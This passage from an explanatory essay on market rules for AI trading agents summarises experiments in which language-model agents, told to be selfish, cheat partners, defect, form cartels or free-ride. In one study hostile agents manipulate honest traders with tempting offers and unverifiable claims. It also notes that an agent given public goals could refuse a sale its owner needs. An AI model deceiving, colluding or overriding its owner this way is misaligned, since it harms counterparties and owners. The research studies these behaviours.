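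Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Market Games*, tested similar ideas with up to 16 learning agents. They compared a market in shares with an "action market", where one agent offers to pay another to take a particular action. In one test environment, a refinery, some agents can either use raw material themselves for a reward of 0.02 or refine it for others, who then gain 5. Without a market, a selfish refiner takes the 0.02. In another environment, agents need the same machines, and each machine is unavailable for eight steps after use, much like a busy loading bay. The highest total reward in every setting came with one of the two markets.

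Not every version helped. One learning method did badly in the action market, probably because it had too many possible offers to consider, and larger dividends made the share market less efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the action market led to cooperation only when the price was negative, meaning that an agent paid 1.9 for taking the suggested action instead of receiving it. An agent could then suggest defection and collect 1.9 if the other defected, which works like a fine.

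In the market-maker game, swapping shares is free and raises each firm's payoff from 0 to 2, so both should want to do it. Schmid and colleagues expect agents with a lot at stake to give shares away so that others care about their results. Real firms are less evenly matched, and one that expects to earn $10 million won't swap half of it for half of a rival's $1 million without being paid the difference. Each firm would also have to trust the other's accounts, since a firm could sell its shares through a subsidiary during a crash and keep the profit for itself. The experiments avoid this problem because the simulation records every reward and enforces every trade.

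Reward shares also make collusion easier, which is a worse problem. In the earlier option example, one speculator bought 200 contracts and made $500, while the other bought 150 and made $375. If each owned half of the other's profit, those orders would earn each of them $437.50, less than the $450 each makes if both buy 150. Buying 150 would then be better whatever the other did. The speculators would have formed a cartel without needing any threat of retaliation. Economists already debate whether fares rise when investment funds own stakes in competing airlines.

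Reward shares give agents a stake in each other's results, but not in the results of anyone else in the market. A contract could limit the sharing to periods when the price has just fallen steeply, which would leave firms competing on ordinary days. An exchange would then have to decide when those periods began and ended.

### Eighteen traders and a mediator

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared eight sets of rules among language-model agents. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods. Each agent lost 1 for every unit it made and gained 3 for every unit of the other two goods it consumed. The agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours each. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen told every agent that it owed the others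 no loyalty and should maximise its own gain. The agents could send messages under all eight sets of rules.

Each market ran for 200 rounds. From round 51, the researchers added hostile agents that always cheated, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average total gain of the original agents.

| Rules | How they work | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade if both sides hand it over | 1,556 |
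| Rewiring | Agents drop bad partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No further rules | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Whoever breaks a signed contract pays 6 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays 1 to file a complaint | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

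Agents paid nothing to use mediation and gave up only the chance to cheat. Only under mediation did the original agents' gains keep rising as the cheats arrived, from 359 in the first 50 rounds to 407 in the last 50. With contracts, agents negotiated too much and completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with messages alone, partly because they saw the penalty as a risk to themselves. Sanctions failed because each agent preferred to let another pay for the punishment.

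Ng and Shen argue that communication alone is not enough to keep such a market going, relying mainly on earlier work by Tewolde and colleagues in which every language model tested defected in social dilemmas unless formal rules discouraged it. Ng and Shen's own experiment suggests otherwise. The market that had only messages did better than four of the seven with extra rules, and its gains fell by just 11% when nearly half of the traders were cheats. However, these agents also dealt with the same neighbours round after round and could see who had cheated them before, which gives even a selfish trader a reason to be honest. That reason is absent when a shipper will never deal with the same haulier again.

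Ng and Shen then tested the mediated market against cleverer hostile agents, writing six versions of their instructions. In the most damaging version, the hostile agents flooded honest agents with tempting offers. They also cited real trades and added claims that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. This lowered the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade continued. Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not make it fail.

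Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, though the gap between mediation and sanctions is large enough to take more seriously. The first and crudest set of hostile instructions raised honest agents' gains by 14%, about as much as the best attack lowered them. Ng and Shen suggest that the hostile agents accidentally added liquidity, but the increase could just as easily be noise. Ng and Shen tried the cleverer attacks only on the mediated market, so nobody knows how well messages alone would have held up.

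This kind of mediator would add little to share trading, because exchanges and clearing houses already make sure that buyers get their shares and sellers get their money. It would be more useful in spot freight, where a platform could hold the shipper's payment until the load arrives. But guaranteeing delivery doesn't persuade anyone to offer a trade, and the problem in 2010 was that too few traders were willing to offer one.

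A mediator with more power could deal with that too. Suppose two market makers can each let it decide whether they stay in the market. If both do, it keeps both in. If only one does, it withdraws that one. A market maker that refuses while its rival accepts can no longer leave the rival exposed, so it gets at most 0 instead of 2. Accepting is never worse than withdrawing alone. Unfortunately, the same mediator could hold two speculators to 150 contracts each, and a court might then see it as the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

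### What rules can't cover

The DeepSeek agents had the same model and selfish goal under all eight sets of rules, yet they did more than twice as well under the best rules as under the worst. This fits the argument in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) that good behaviour depends on the trading venue as well as the agents. If a venue rewards racing or manipulation, agents that learn will tend to discover this, however carefully they were designed.

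Inverso and colleagues want exchanges to describe their matching rules in exact mathematical terms. Computer scientists could then prove, for example, that an exchange always gives priority to the best price and never leaves a buyer and a seller with compatible offers unmatched. Simulations can't prove this because they only cover some of the possible sequences of orders. But Inverso and colleagues accept that sniping, strategic delay, liquidity and stability also depend on how agents respond to the rules. As far as anyone knows, the exchanges were following their matching rules perfectly when Accenture shares sold for one cent in 2010.

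There may also be a limit to what any rules can achieve. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues (2026) that under incomplete contracts, which don't specify what to do in every situation, no mechanism can completely close the gap between what self-interested agents do in equilibrium and the best outcome for the group. The stub quotes of 2010 illustrate the problem, because market makers could meet their duty to keep quoting by offering to buy at one cent. The SEC later banned such offers, but a regulator can't list in advance every useless offer a program might make.

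Huang and colleagues propose changing the agents as well. They told their agents to maximise the group's welfare, and found that agents that give weight to others' gains can close the gap that rules leave. Breeden's idea of building public policy goals into agents' objectives is similar. In the first market-maker game, an agent that values the other's payoff at more than a quarter of its own will stay if it expects the other to stay. To stay whatever the other does, it must value that payoff at more than two-thirds of its own.

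Few owners would voluntarily choose an agent with public goals, because a more selfish rival could leave the market and profit at its expense. Somebody would have to make those goals compulsory and check that they stay in the agent's instructions, which an owner can rewrite in a minute. The goals would also have to cover the welfare of investors on the other side of the trades, because traders that care only about each other are a cartel. Even a well-chosen goal can conflict with the owner's needs, for example if an agent refuses to sell during a crash when its owner needs cash for a house purchase the next day.

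More capable models won't necessarily cooperate more. Ng and Shen describe a 2025 experiment with a common fund, in which conventional language models kept contributions at 69% to 94%. Contributions were 27% to 63% with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and some of these models explained that it was profitable to let others contribute. Those models are now old, but their successors are presumably at least as good at identifying the selfish choice.

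### The price of steady prices

Rules that succeed in keeping prices steady can have a cost of their own. Kizilkale and Mannor (2011), in *Regulation, Volatility and Efficiency in Continuous-Time Markets*, studied electricity markets, where power stations take time to start up and customers take time to cut back. In their model, a regulator adjusts the price to minimise the expected total, over time, of

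*g* + *r* × *u*².

Here *g* is the net cost to society, including production and blackouts, *u* is how fast the price changes, and *r* is the weight the regulator gives to avoiding fast changes. Kizilkale and Mannor prove that if supply and demand tend to return to an average level and costs have a simple quadratic form, the social cost rises as *r* rises.

Numbers from their simulation help show why. At a price of *p* dollars, customers want 75 − *p* megawatts and power station operators want to supply *p* − 25, so the market balances at $50 and 25 megawatts. Both sides adjust gradually, at a rate of about 5% of the remaining distance per unit of time. Suppose a heatwave adds 10 megawatts to demand, so that customers want 35 megawatts and get 25. The market would now balance at $55 and 30 megawatts. If the price goes straight to $55, the shortage is still 7.5 megawatts after about six units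 of time. A more volatile price ends the shortage much sooner. If it jumps to $70 first, both sides reach 30 megawatts in those six units of time, and the price can then drop to $55 and stay there.

Kizilkale and Mannor extended the model to a market with no regulator, where many suppliers and customers set the price through their bids and each bears a cost for changing its bid. They found the same trade-off. The result for the regulator isn't surprising, because giving more weight to one aim usually means sacrificing some of another. The model also doesn't show how large the loss would be in a real market.

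Price swings in this model are useful because they bring in supply and discourage demand. The crash in Accenture's shares did neither, so a rule that prevented it might have done no harm. Spot freight is more like electricity than shares. If a storm closes one port, a sudden rise in rates at the next one attracts trucks from further away. A platform that capped rises at 5% a day would have steadier prices, but containers would sit on the quay while trucks in the next region drove home empty.
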